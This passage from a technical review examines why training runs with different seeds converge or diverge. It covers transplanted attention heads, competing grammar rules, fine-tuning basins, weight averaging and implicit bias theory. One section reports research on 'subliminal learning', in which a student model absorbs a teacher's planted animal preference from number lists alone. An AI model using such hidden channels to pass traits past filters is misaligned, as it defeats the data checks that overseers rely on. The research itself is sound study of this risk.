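2. Give the prompt to the later checkpoint and record the attention pattern of every head.
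3. Give the same prompt to the earlier checkpoint, but replace one head's pattern with the recorded one. Keep all the earlier checkpoint's weights.
4. Note how much the probability of the correct token changes, and repeat this for every head.
5. Replace the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect, all at once.

The transplant recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, but no single head was enough. In the copying task, for example, one head had to attend to the previous token while another found the item to copy.

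This is good evidence that the patterns were the main thing the earlier checkpoint lacked. But the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the transplant would probably work less well on a new prompt. The result also doesn't explain why the patterns develop earlier with one seed than with another.

Using single prompts is a bigger limitation. A model can learn to copy one string much earlier than another, so the measured times depend partly on the prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts, only seven of the ten models with 410 million parameters could complete all of them, so the perfect score at that size applies to one particular string. In these seven models, the most important heads for two different prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads.

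An artificial task helps explain why patterns arrive suddenly. The input is a row of 16 random bits, and each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A network that attends to only two of the right three bits can do no better than guess, because the missing bit flips the answer half the time. Partial progress therefore barely lowers the loss, which stays flat until some attention heads attend to a complete set of three. Runs from different seeds learned the sets in different orders and at different times. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention toward the right bits, the network learned the task almost immediately.

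More heads also helped, and the researchers suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately. If each head had an independent 5% chance of finding it by a given point in training, at least one would succeed 34% of the time with 8 heads and 81% of the time with 32. The chance of success would then rise gradually with model size, as in the invented example of the five sizes. But the heads share the same input and loss, so their searches are unlikely to be fully independent.

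Other research has found more regular timing. *PolyPythias* concludes that core skills emerge at a consistent stage whatever the seed, based partly on averages over many questions, which smooth out differences between single prompts. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for the number of training steps before induction heads appear:

steps = e^13.54 × B^(−0.470) × C^(−0.589),

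where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is their length in tokens. The numbers are averages over three seeds, and the formula fits closely. Doubling the batch size, for instance, reduces the number of steps by 28%. However, the predicted onset ranges from about 18,000 steps to about 700 across the six settings repeated with several seeds. A formula can explain most of such a large range and still leave moderate differences between seeds.

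### Two rules that fit the same sentences

Runs can also split when all of them have mastered the training task. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using 50 seeds per dataset. One training example turns "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb ("does") to the front, or by moving the main clause's auxiliary, which is the correct rule in English. All the training questions fit both rules.

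The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The correct question moves the main clause's auxiliary: "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that moves the first auxiliary instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every run scored 100% on new sentences of the kind used in training, but on this test the main-clause rule scores 100% and the first-auxiliary rule scores 0%.

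The networks also had to copy some statements unchanged. These statements never showed how to form a question, but they influenced which rule a network learned. When none of them had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the "who doesn't sing" example, none of the 50 seeds led to the correct rule. When all of them had such a clause, the runs strongly favored the correct rule. With a mixture, some runs settled on each rule, and many kept swinging between the two during training.

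The groups at 0% and 100% are clear only if one leaves out the unstable runs. This selection favors extreme scores to some extent, because accuracy that stays near 0% or 100% has little room to swing. It can't be the whole explanation, since runs can also be stable without following either rule throughout. This happened when the copied statements had too few distinct grammatical structures:

| Distinct structures in the copied statements | Result when all of them favored the correct rule |
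|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | stable, but the correct rule works only on familiar structures |
| 5 to 20 | unstable, with different results for different seeds |
| 50 or more | runs reliably settle on the correct rule |

The same pattern appeared with data that favored the wrong rule. When 99% of the copied statements had the simpler structure, more variety in the remaining 1% made runs settle on the first-auxiliary rule. So diverse data made runs settle on the same rule, and the proportion of simpler statements determined which rule it was.

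The training objective matters too. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues found in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that transformers often failed to learn rules based on sentence structure when trained with some other objectives, such as classification.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the question experiment with 80 seeds per setting and trained for twice as many steps. When 90% of the copied statements favored the correct rule, three-layer networks formed a single group at about 70% accuracy. Six-layer networks split into groups, with most at 100% and some at 0%. The split remained even when all the copied statements favored the correct rule, possibly because those statements were not diverse enough.

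### Late runs and equally good solutions

Making the model larger eliminated the failed runs on the copying prompt but split the runs into separate groups on the grammar task. The effect of size probably depends on whether the training data penalize the failing runs.

A model that can't copy has a higher loss whenever its training text repeats a string, so gradient descent could still reduce that loss, and the model may simply learn to copy later than other runs. If runs learned a skill at times spread evenly between steps 50,000 and 150,000, half would have it at step 100,000, and the scores at that step would form two groups even though the learning times varied smoothly. More training would bring the groups together, as would a larger model or more relevant data if they speed up learning. *The emergence of sparse attention* supports this for small transformers, where the time at which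 attention patterns appeared followed power laws and repetition in the data could make them appear much sooner.

By contrast, a network that always moves the first auxiliary makes no mistakes on the training questions, so more questions of the same kind won't correct it. A larger network can apply the wrong rule more consistently. Training on questions where the two rules disagree would penalize the wrong rule directly, as the few HANS-like examples in MNLI apparently did for BERT.

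Larger networks can still help when both solutions fit the data. On the addition task, a method that works only up to 35 digits fits the problems as well as a general one, yet the share of successful runs rose with network size, though some runs failed even at the largest sizes. On the counting task, success became less likely over a range of widths before the failed group disappeared in the largest networks.

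The overall training loss is a poor guide to whether the failing runs are late in learning the skill or have found another solution that fits the training data. A rarely used skill hardly changes the average loss, so ordinary variation between seeds would hide the difference. A better test would compare the groups' losses only on training examples that require the skill. A higher loss in the failing group would suggest that it is late, while equal losses would suggest that both solutions fit the data.

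## Does starting from one pretrained model make fine-tuned models converge?

The networks that learned different rules for forming questions all started from random weights. Most models in practical use start from a pretrained network, and fine-tuning adjusts its parameters to a narrower task. Copies fine-tuned with different seeds usually end up much more alike than networks trained from scratch. But some of the hundred BERT models tested on HANS learned different rules even though they shared nearly all their starting weights.

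### Why the copies stay close

Fine-tuning tends to move the parameters only a short way. Write θ₀ for the pretrained parameters and θ₀ + δ for a fine-tuned copy. If δ is small, the copy's output for an input x is approximately

f(x; θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)δ,

where J(x) records how strongly the output responds to each parameter at θ₀. In this approximation the output is linear in δ, so averaging two copies' parameters also averages their outputs. With the usual losses, an average of two outputs never has a higher loss than the two outputs have on average, so there can be no loss barrier between the copies.

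The approximation gets worse as the copies move apart. The network f(x) = a·b·x shows this exactly. Suppose pretraining ended at (a, b) = (1, 2) and the new task requires 2.2x. One copy raises a and ends at (1.1, 2), while another raises b and ends at (1, 2.2). Their average, (1.05, 2.1), computes 2.205x, which is almost right. Two networks trained separately might end at (1, 2.2) and (2.2, 1), whose average computes 2.56x. The error in the average is −(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)/4, so halving both differences cuts it to a quarter.

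The copies also inherit the pretrained model's order of hidden units, and two units would have to change a lot to swap roles. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) provide direct evidence of this in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*. They joined the lower layers of one fine-tuned BERT to the upper layers of another without training an adapter between them, and accuracy hardly fell when the join was in the early layers. Two networks with unrelated unit orders would fail this test even if they had learned the same features.

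### Fine-tuned networks and networks trained from scratch

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared the two kinds of training directly. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays and on three other sets of images. They also trained the same architecture on each set from random weights. These are the distances between the resulting lists of parameters:

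| Images | Pretrained network to a fine-tuned copy | Between two fine-tuned copies | Between two networks trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 165 | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 157 | 178 | 822 |
| Quick drawings | 195 | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 237 | 200 | 255 |

We can use these distances to estimate how much of their movement the copies share. If two copies each move a distance d from the same start and end a distance D apart, the cosine of the angle between their movements is 1 − D²/(2d²). Unrelated movements in a space with millions of dimensions would have a cosine near 0, which would put the two photograph networks about 233 apart instead of 193. The actual cosines are 0.31 to 0.38 for the first three sets, which means roughly a third of the squared movement is shared, and 0.64 for the X-rays, which means nearly two thirds is. This assumes that both copies moved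 equally far. Some of the shared movement may also come from the training procedure rather than the task, since weight decay, for example, shrinks the same weights in every copy.

The copies' internal features were also more similar to each other than to the pretrained network's. On the X-rays, the CKA between two fine-tuned copies was 0.82 in the first of the network's four main stages and 0.16 in the last, compared with 0.46 and 0.05 between a copy and the pretrained network. Pairs trained from scratch never scored above 0.05. That is surprisingly low for the early layers, which other researchers found fairly interchangeable between separately trained image classifiers, so the exact values may depend on how Neyshabur and colleagues calculated them. Two fine-tuned copies also differed less in which images they got wrong than a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch did.

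Neyshabur and colleagues generally found no barrier between fine-tuned copies. In the region around two copies trained on photographs, test error averaged 21.1% and typically stayed within 0.4 points of that. Networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when they started from identical random weights. On the X-rays, a small barrier separated even the best and final checkpoints of a single run from scratch.

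Sharing initial weights is therefore not enough to make networks converge to the same basin. In the branching experiment by Frankle and colleagues, copies of a network likewise reached the same basin only if they had trained together for a while before splitting. Fine-tuning is similar, with a very long shared phase followed by a change of dataset.

It isn't clear how long that phase has to be. Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned from earlier pretraining checkpoints, and suggest that the benefit levels off once pretraining enters its final basin. But entering the basin at a single point in pretraining can't explain why accuracy on quick drawings stopped improving around checkpoint 10 while accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about checkpoint 60.

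### Averaging the weights

Some networks on the line between two fine-tuned copies did slightly better than either copy. Wortsman and colleagues turned this effect into a method in *Model soups* (2022). They fine-tuned one pretrained model many times with different settings and averaged the weights of the results. In the version called a greedy soup, they added a model to the average only if doing so improved accuracy on held-out data. A soup made from fine-tuned copies of a large image model reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time, and takes no more compute to run than a single model.

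The split into shared and separate movement suggests why this works. Averaging n copies keeps the shared part and reduces the squared length of the separate parts to 1/n. For the photograph networks, where the shared part is about 31%, an average of ten copies would keep 0.31 + 0.69/10 ≈ 38% of the squared movement. It would lie about 102 from the pretrained network, compared with 165 for each copy. Shrinking the separate parts helps if they are mostly noise from the seed, but if they contain different solutions to the task, the average may have none of them.

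### Copies that end in different basins

The BERT models tested on HANS clearly reached different solutions. According to Brown and colleagues, Juneja and colleagues (2022) grouped the hundred models by whether a loss barrier separated them, and found essentially the same two groups as when they grouped them by HANS score. The models that relied on word overlap lay in one basin, and those that made some use of grammar lay in another.

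Brown and colleagues then located the difference inside the network. They took the ten best and ten worst models on the part of HANS where word overlap is misleading. For all 190 pairs, they joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of the other and tested the result on MNLI, the dataset used for fine-tuning. Joining models from different groups barely reduced accuracy if the join was early, but accuracy dropped significantly once more than three quarters of the layers came from the first model. Joining models from the same group barely reduced accuracy at any depth. CKA also separated the groups in the same late layers.

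This fits the ResNet results, where the distance between copies grew toward the output. Researchers can also detect the two groups without unfamiliar data, since both tests used only MNLI. However, Brown and colleagues compared only the extremes, so their experiment doesn't show whether the eighty models in between fall cleanly into two groups.

Juneja's finding doesn't necessarily contradict that of Neyshabur and colleagues. If runs split evenly between two basins, about half of all pairs have no barrier between them, so an experiment with one pair per dataset could easily miss the split. The tasks also differed, and perhaps fewer competing rules fit the image datasets.

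Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found what looks like a similar split in image models. They fine-tuned CLIP models, pretrained to match pictures with captions, to judge whether two objects in an image were identical. Across five seeds, a vision transformer fine-tuned on random closed curves had a median accuracy of 99.6% on new curves. Its median accuracy was also high on handwritten characters (97.7%), colored shapes (99.1%) and photographs of objects (96.7%), none of which were in its fine-tuning data. But one of the five seeds did substantially worse on all three unfamiliar sets. When a CLIP ResNet was fine-tuned on handwritten characters, two of the five seeds did substantially worse on unfamiliar sets.

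Tartaglini and colleagues report that these runs differed only in the order of the training images. If the small classifier added on top of CLIP also started from the same weights in every run, then data order alone determined whether a run learned a general rule. The failure rate is much less certain, because one failure in five runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

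### Fine-tuning that fails outright

Some fine-tuned models differ because a run went badly, not because it found another good solution. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. These are the standard deviations of accuracy between runs, in points:

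| Model | On the test set | With test-set noise removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Nearly all the variation between BERT-base runs is noise from the test set. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points. For BERT-large, some runs really are better than others, and test accuracies ranged over more than 15 points. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large many times and kept the best run. Jordan's results support this strategy for BERT-large, but for BERT-base it would mostly select runs that happened to suit the validation set.

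A few failed runs could produce the whole spread for BERT-large. If one run in fifty scored 15 points below the others and the rest were equally good, the standard deviation would be 15 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 2.1 points. Most copies would then agree well, and the standard deviation would mainly measure how often fine-tuning fails.

Dodge and colleagues also separated the two random choices in fine-tuning BERT, the starting weights of the new classifier and the order of the data. Both contributed about equally to the variation in performance, even though the classifier is a tiny part of the network. This resembles the ResNets trained from scratch, where every source of randomness had about the same effect. Some starting weights for the classifier worked well on all the tasks they tried, so part of the effect did not depend on the data.

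Mosbach and colleagues proposed three remedies in the same year: raise the learning rate gradually at the start, train longer with a smaller learning rate, and use bias correction in the optimizer, Adam. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the second takes much longer to catch up. With Adam's standard settings and a constant gradient, step t is too large by a factor of

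(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

if there is no correction. The factor is 3.2 at the first step, about 6.5 at the tenth and still 3.2 at the hundredth. All three remedies therefore limit how far a single step can push the network, which should help keep it in the region where the copies behave alike. This may be why they work, though smaller steps also make training more stable in general.

### A preference hidden in numbers

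A shared starting point can also make one model pick up another's traits from data that seem to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
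2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student, which never sees the instruction, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student may answer "cat" much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models initialized independently, and proved a theorem that suggests why.

"Initialization" in the theorem means the parameters from which fine-tuning starts. Suppose teacher and student both start from θ₀ and the teacher has moved by a small amount δ. On any input x, its output has changed by about J(x)δ. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, it moves by

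s = η J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ,

where η is a small positive number. To see whether this is toward the teacher, multiply s and δ entry by entry and add up the products. The result is η‖J(x)δ‖², which can't be negative. So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the teacher acquired its trait by a small gradient step on some loss, δ points down the slope of that loss, and the student's step lowers the loss too (or at least doesn't raise it).

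A student with another starting point has a different J(x), and the gap between its output and the teacher's reflects every difference between the two models. Copying the teacher's numbers is therefore not guaranteed to move the student toward the teacher's preference.

The theorem doesn't show that the effect is large. It is also about small steps and complete outputs, whereas the students in the experiment are trained for many steps, using only the numbers the teacher happened to produce.

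### How much of the starting point must be shared?

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which parts of a shared history matter. They used 160-million-parameter *PolyPythias* models, some of which share their random starting weights but not their data order. They also trained two models that share the data order but not the starting weights. For each teacher-student pair, they compared students trained on the biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. They counted a student as a success if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did.

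| What teacher and student share | Successful students | Median gain among successful students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything: the same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Random starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared start is not necessary for transfer, since the number of successes was far above chance in every row. But transfer was much stronger when teacher and student were copies of one pretrained model. Sharing only the random weights from before pretraining also made a clear difference, even after 143,000 separate training steps. Another model family, OLMo, did not show this benefit from shared random weights. In that family, 37% of students succeeded when only the random weights were shared and 48% when only the training corpus was, compared with 86% for copies of the same model.

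The theorem doesn't predict transfer between separately pretrained models, so some of that transfer probably has another cause. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number came first. Between copies of the same model, these random lists still produced 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Separately pretrained models might associate some of the same numbers with the same words because they were trained on similar text. This is a guess, since the random lists were tested only between copies of the same model.

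Copies of one model don't always transfer the trait either, and the method of fine-tuning seems to matter a great deal. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, to get

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where α is a scaling factor and the rank r is the number of columns in B. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was only 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256.

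The result also depended on the prompt, falling from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers removed the model's standard opening instructions before asking the question. The seed used to generate the teacher's numbers, which determined what the student saw, affected the result much more than the seed used to train the student.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, likewise found that transfer is usually absent when all the weights are trained. LoRA, a penalty on the size of the weight changes, or more data could produce it. LoRA isn't necessary, though, because Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia-160M with all the weights trained. How common the effect is also depends on the model. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports strong transfer in Qwen2.5-7B, while *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models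 when the teacher got its preference from a prompt.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the constraints push the student toward simple solutions. A constrained student has fewer ways to reproduce the teacher's numbers without also acquiring the teacher's preference than a student that can change all its weights freely. This would also explain why a very low rank fails, if it leaves the student too constrained to learn the numbers. On this view, a shared start lets the student reach the teacher's solution, and the constraints make that outcome more likely.

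### Can starting weights outweigh the architecture?

If starting weights are chosen well enough, they can even make different architectures perform alike. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, trained 430 models from four families, including convolutional networks and transformers. They used meta-learning, which searches for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task quickly. For each practice task, the network takes one step

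θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ),

where L is the loss on a few examples and α holds a separate step size for every parameter (⊙ multiplies entry by entry). The method then adjusts θ and α to lower the loss of θ′ on other examples from the same task.

In one experiment, the networks had to learn a rule about colored shapes, such as "red and large", from a few examples. Some saw the shapes as pictures and others as strings of bits, which made seven combinations of architecture and input. The table gives the lowest and highest average accuracy among them:

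| Examples | Random start, 200 steps | Learned start, 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64–73% | 82–86% |
| 10 | 78–86% | 94–95% |
| 15 | 86–91% | 96–97% |

The learned start reduced the gap between the best and worst combination from about 10 points to 3.5 with five examples, and from 5 points to 1 with fifteen. Part of the reduction occurs because accuracies close to 100% can't differ much. The step sizes were also learned, so the starting weights don't account for all of it. Bencomo and colleagues compared only accuracies, not individual answers.

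The agreement did not extend to unfamiliar tasks. For modular arithmetic, the networks were trained on odd moduli and then tested on even ones. With 20 examples given as pictures, the average squared error rose from 0.12 to 0.87 for the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and from 0.88 to 2.48 for the transformer. All four families did badly on tasks far from those they were trained on. So a good starting point can make very different networks perform similarly, but apparently only on tasks like those used to produce it.

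### Seeds in current language models

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows that fine-tuning runs of a current model can converge in one respect and not in another. Its three runs trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about 36 billion parameters, to reason in Greek. They used LoRA with rank 32, which trains a product BA that is added to a frozen weight matrix W. The seed set the data order and the starting values of A. B normally starts at zero, so BA is zero and all runs start as the same function. But if G is the gradient for the full matrix W, the first step of plain gradient descent changes the combined weights by an amount proportional to −GAᵀA, so each run follows the gradient only along the 32 random directions in its own A.

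| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the required final line | Typical length of reasoning (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 |

All three models reasoned in Greek, which the original model never did in 1,000 attempts, and they wrote at similar length. The second run scored low mainly because of the logic questions, and it also left out the required final line much more often. The answer to each logic question is true, false or unknown. In one comparison, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognized from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead, while its results on false and unknown statements hardly changed. That looks more like a change in how readily the model commits to an answer than a loss of reasoning ability.

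The standard deviation of the three average scores was 4.4 points, but with so few runs the true value could be from 2.3 to 27.7. If it is 4.4, researchers would need about 11 runs per recipe to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect a difference of 3.2. Few groups have the resources to fine-tune a model of this size that many times, so the differences reported in many published comparisons of fine-tuning recipes may be mostly due to the seed.

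Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it imitate examples, might reduce some of this variation. In a related version of the Greek model, it cut the share of answers without the required final line from 24% to 2.5%, and a control run with random rewards showed no such improvement. Leaving out that line was one of the behaviors that differed most between seeds, so directly rewarding models for including it could make runs more similar. Testing this would take several reinforcement-learning runs with different seeds, because the existing result only compares a model before and after reinforcement learning.

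## Which solution does gradient descent prefer when many fit the data?

Fine-tuned copies of one model tend to agree partly because they start from the same weights. Networks trained from scratch with different seeds start from different weights, so if they agree anyway, training must favor the same solution. Theorists studying implicit bias try to identify that solution. Their exact results are mostly about very simple models, some of which we can work through by hand.

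### Regression keeps part of the starting point

Take the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and one training example, the input (1, 1) with the desired output 2. The squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Its slope is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 2) for both weights. Every step therefore changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, and w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value:

| Start | w₁ − w₂ | End | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, −1) |
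|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.1) | 0.4 | (1.2, 0.8) | 2 | 0.4 |
| (−0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 | (0.7, 1.3) | 2 | −0.6 |

Both runs reach zero loss, but they give different answers at (1, −1).

The same thing happens in any linear model with more weights than examples. The slope of the loss on a training input xₙ is always some number times xₙ, so after t steps the weights are

w(t) = w(0) + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_N x_N,

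where x₁ to x_N are now whole training inputs and only the numbers c₁ to c_N change. The weighted sums of the training inputs form their span. Training can't change any part of w(0) that is perpendicular to the span, which is (0.2, −0.2) in the first run and (−0.3, 0.3) in the second. Exactly one zero-loss solution lies within reach, and it is the one closest to the start. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, state this for squared error and similar losses. They assume that the data can be fitted exactly and that training reaches zero loss. The step size then makes no difference.

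If training starts at zero, the closest solution is also the smallest one. Here it is (1, 1), whose squared weights add up to 2, compared with 2.08 and 2.18 for the runs in the table. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives the general formula for this solution, Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where the rows of X are the training inputs and y lists the desired outputs. Any start in the span of the training inputs, such as (0.5, 0.5), leads to the same solution, but a random start almost never lies in that span.

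Weight decay can remove the remaining influence of the starting weights. Suppose we add λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss and use steps of size η. Each step then multiplies w₁ − w₂ by 1 − 2ηλ, so the difference between the weights shrinks toward zero. Every run ends with both weights equal to 2/(2 + λ), which is 0.995 for λ = 0.01. As λ approaches zero, this solution approaches (1, 1), the same solution that gradient descent reaches without weight decay when both weights start at zero.

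This takes longer when weight decay is weaker. With η = 0.1, removing 99% of the difference takes about 2,300 steps if λ is 0.01 and about 230,000 if λ is 0.0001. A training run that uses weight decay can therefore stop long before the decay has removed the effect of the seed.

Data order doesn't change the solution training converges to if the data can be fitted exactly. A step on one batch adds a weighted sum of that batch's inputs to the weights, so the weights still equal their starting values plus a weighted sum of training inputs. Only one zero-loss solution has that form. Without an exact fit, order can matter. Suppose the input (1, 1) appears twice, with desired outputs 2 and 3, and each step uses one of the two examples and moves the output halfway to its target. If the examples alternate, the output eventually switches between 2.33 and 2.67, so the final output depends on which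 example came last.

### Classification: the start survives but stops mattering

A classifier with labels +1 and −1 only needs an output with the right sign, but the usual losses, such as the exponential loss e^(−yf(x)), keep falling as that output grows. If the data are linearly separable (some linear classifier gets every training example right), no finite weights minimize the loss. Gradient descent then makes the weights grow forever, so only their direction can converge.

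Train the same model on the input (1, 1) with the label +1. The loss is e^(−(w₁ + w₂)), its slope is again equal for both weights, and w₁ − w₂ again keeps its starting value. But with very small steps, the sum of the weights is now

w₁ + w₂ = ln(2t + e^(0.2)),

where t is the step size times the number of steps and 0.2 is the starting sum in both runs. The sum never stops growing, and both runs slowly turn toward the direction (1, 1):

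| Training time t | Loss | Angle between the two runs' weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 135° |
| 100 | 0.005 | 10.8° |
| 10⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.8° |
| 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.0° |
| 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.5° |

In regression, the weights converge to a finite solution, so whatever remains of the initial weights makes up a fixed share of the final ones. In classification, that remainder stays the same size while the learned part keeps growing, so its share shrinks.

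The general theorem comes from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They proved that

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the smallest vector for which yₙ(ŵ · xₙ) is at least 1 on every training example. This is the maximum-margin separator, the linear classifier whose boundary stays as far as possible from the closest training examples. In our example ŵ is (½, ½). The remainder ρ(t) contains what is left of the start and stays bounded for almost every dataset. The theorem assumes linearly separable data, a smooth loss that falls exponentially for large outputs, and a fixed step size small enough for training to converge. It holds for every starting point.

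The margin matters because the loss falls exponentially. If one example has an output of 10 in the right direction and another has 12, the first affects the weights e² ≈ 7 times as strongly. If all the weights double, the outputs are 20 and 24, and the ratio becomes e⁴ ≈ 55. Eventually the examples closest to the boundary determine the direction almost by themselves. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the result doesn't hold for losses that fall too slowly. Using random batches or adding momentum doesn't change the limiting direction, according to the review of earlier work in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026). The order of the data therefore doesn't affect that direction either.

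However, the effect of the starting point fades extremely slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance from the limiting direction falls only like 1/ln t, so halving the angle in the table requires squaring the training time. The maximum-margin separator puts the input (1, −0.9) in the positive class. The first run classifies it correctly throughout, but the second doesn't until t is about 45,000. For (1, −0.99), the second run wouldn't do so until t is about 4 × 10⁵¹. At (1, −1), which is exactly on the limiting boundary, the runs never agree because their outputs stay at 0.4 and −0.6.

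Nacson and colleagues found that step sizes that grow as the gradients shrink can speed this up to a rate of ln t/√t. With ordinary training, there is little sign that the influence of the starting weights fades quickly in real networks either. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, and the size of its last layer's weights only doubled between epoch 50 and the end, from 13.6 to 27.5. If what remained of the starting weights behaved as it does in the linear model, training for eighty times as long would only have halved its share.

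### In networks, the margin problem can have several answers

Lyu and Li (2019) extended the margin result to homogeneous networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. The network a·b·x has order 2, and a relu network without bias terms (constants added to the units' inputs) has an order equal to its number of layers.

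They assume an exponential-type loss that, at some point in training, falls low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. For gradient descent with finite steps, the network's output must also depend smoothly on the parameters. This excludes relu, so their result for relu networks covers only gradient flow, the idealized case of infinitely small steps.

Under these conditions, a smoothed version of the margin, adjusted for the size of the parameters, never decreases. Any direction that the parameters θ settle into satisfies the first-order conditions of this problem:

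minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yₙf(θ; xₙ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

These conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions) extend the rule that the slope is zero at a minimum. Only the best solution meets them in a linear model, but several points can meet them in a network, including some that are not the best, just as a curve can be flat at several places.

A network with two parameters shows what this means for seeds. Let f(x) = u₁³x₁ + u₂³x₂, and train it on the input (1, 1) with the label +1. Among parameters that aren't negative, three points satisfy the conditions:

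| (u₁, u₂) | Sum of squares | Function |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | x₁ |
| (0, 1) | 1 | x₂ |
| (0.79, 0.79) | 1.26 | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |

With exponential loss and very small steps, 1/u₁ − 1/u₂ stays constant if both parameters start positive. Starting from (0.2, 0.1), the constant is −5. As u₁ grows without limit, 1/u₁ approaches zero, so u₂ can't grow beyond 1/5, and the function approaches a multiple of x₁. Starting from (0.1, 0.2) instead, it approaches a multiple of x₂. Training leads to the third point, which has a smaller margin, only if the two parameters start exactly equal.

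These two runs give opposite answers at (1, −1), and longer training makes both more confident. They fit the training data equally well, as did the networks that learned different rules for forming questions.

Lyu and Li acknowledge that gradient descent need not reach the largest possible margin, and suggest that first-order conditions may be the best one can prove without further assumptions. They also constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction of the parameters circles forever. In 2020, Ji and Telgarsky proved that the direction does converge for a broad class of homogeneous networks, but different runs may still converge to different directions.

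### Large and small starting weights

Regression has a similar complication once a model has more than one layer, because the preferred solution can depend on how large the starting weights are. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked this out for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own weights:

f(x) = Σ (pᵢ² − qᵢ²)xᵢ.

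This is still a linear function of x, with coefficients βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ². Suppose all the weights pᵢ and qᵢ start at the same value α, so that the network's output is initially zero. If gradient flow on the squared error reaches zero loss, Woodworth and colleagues prove that it selects the solution with the smallest value of

Q(β) = α² Σ g(βᵢ/α²), where g(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2).

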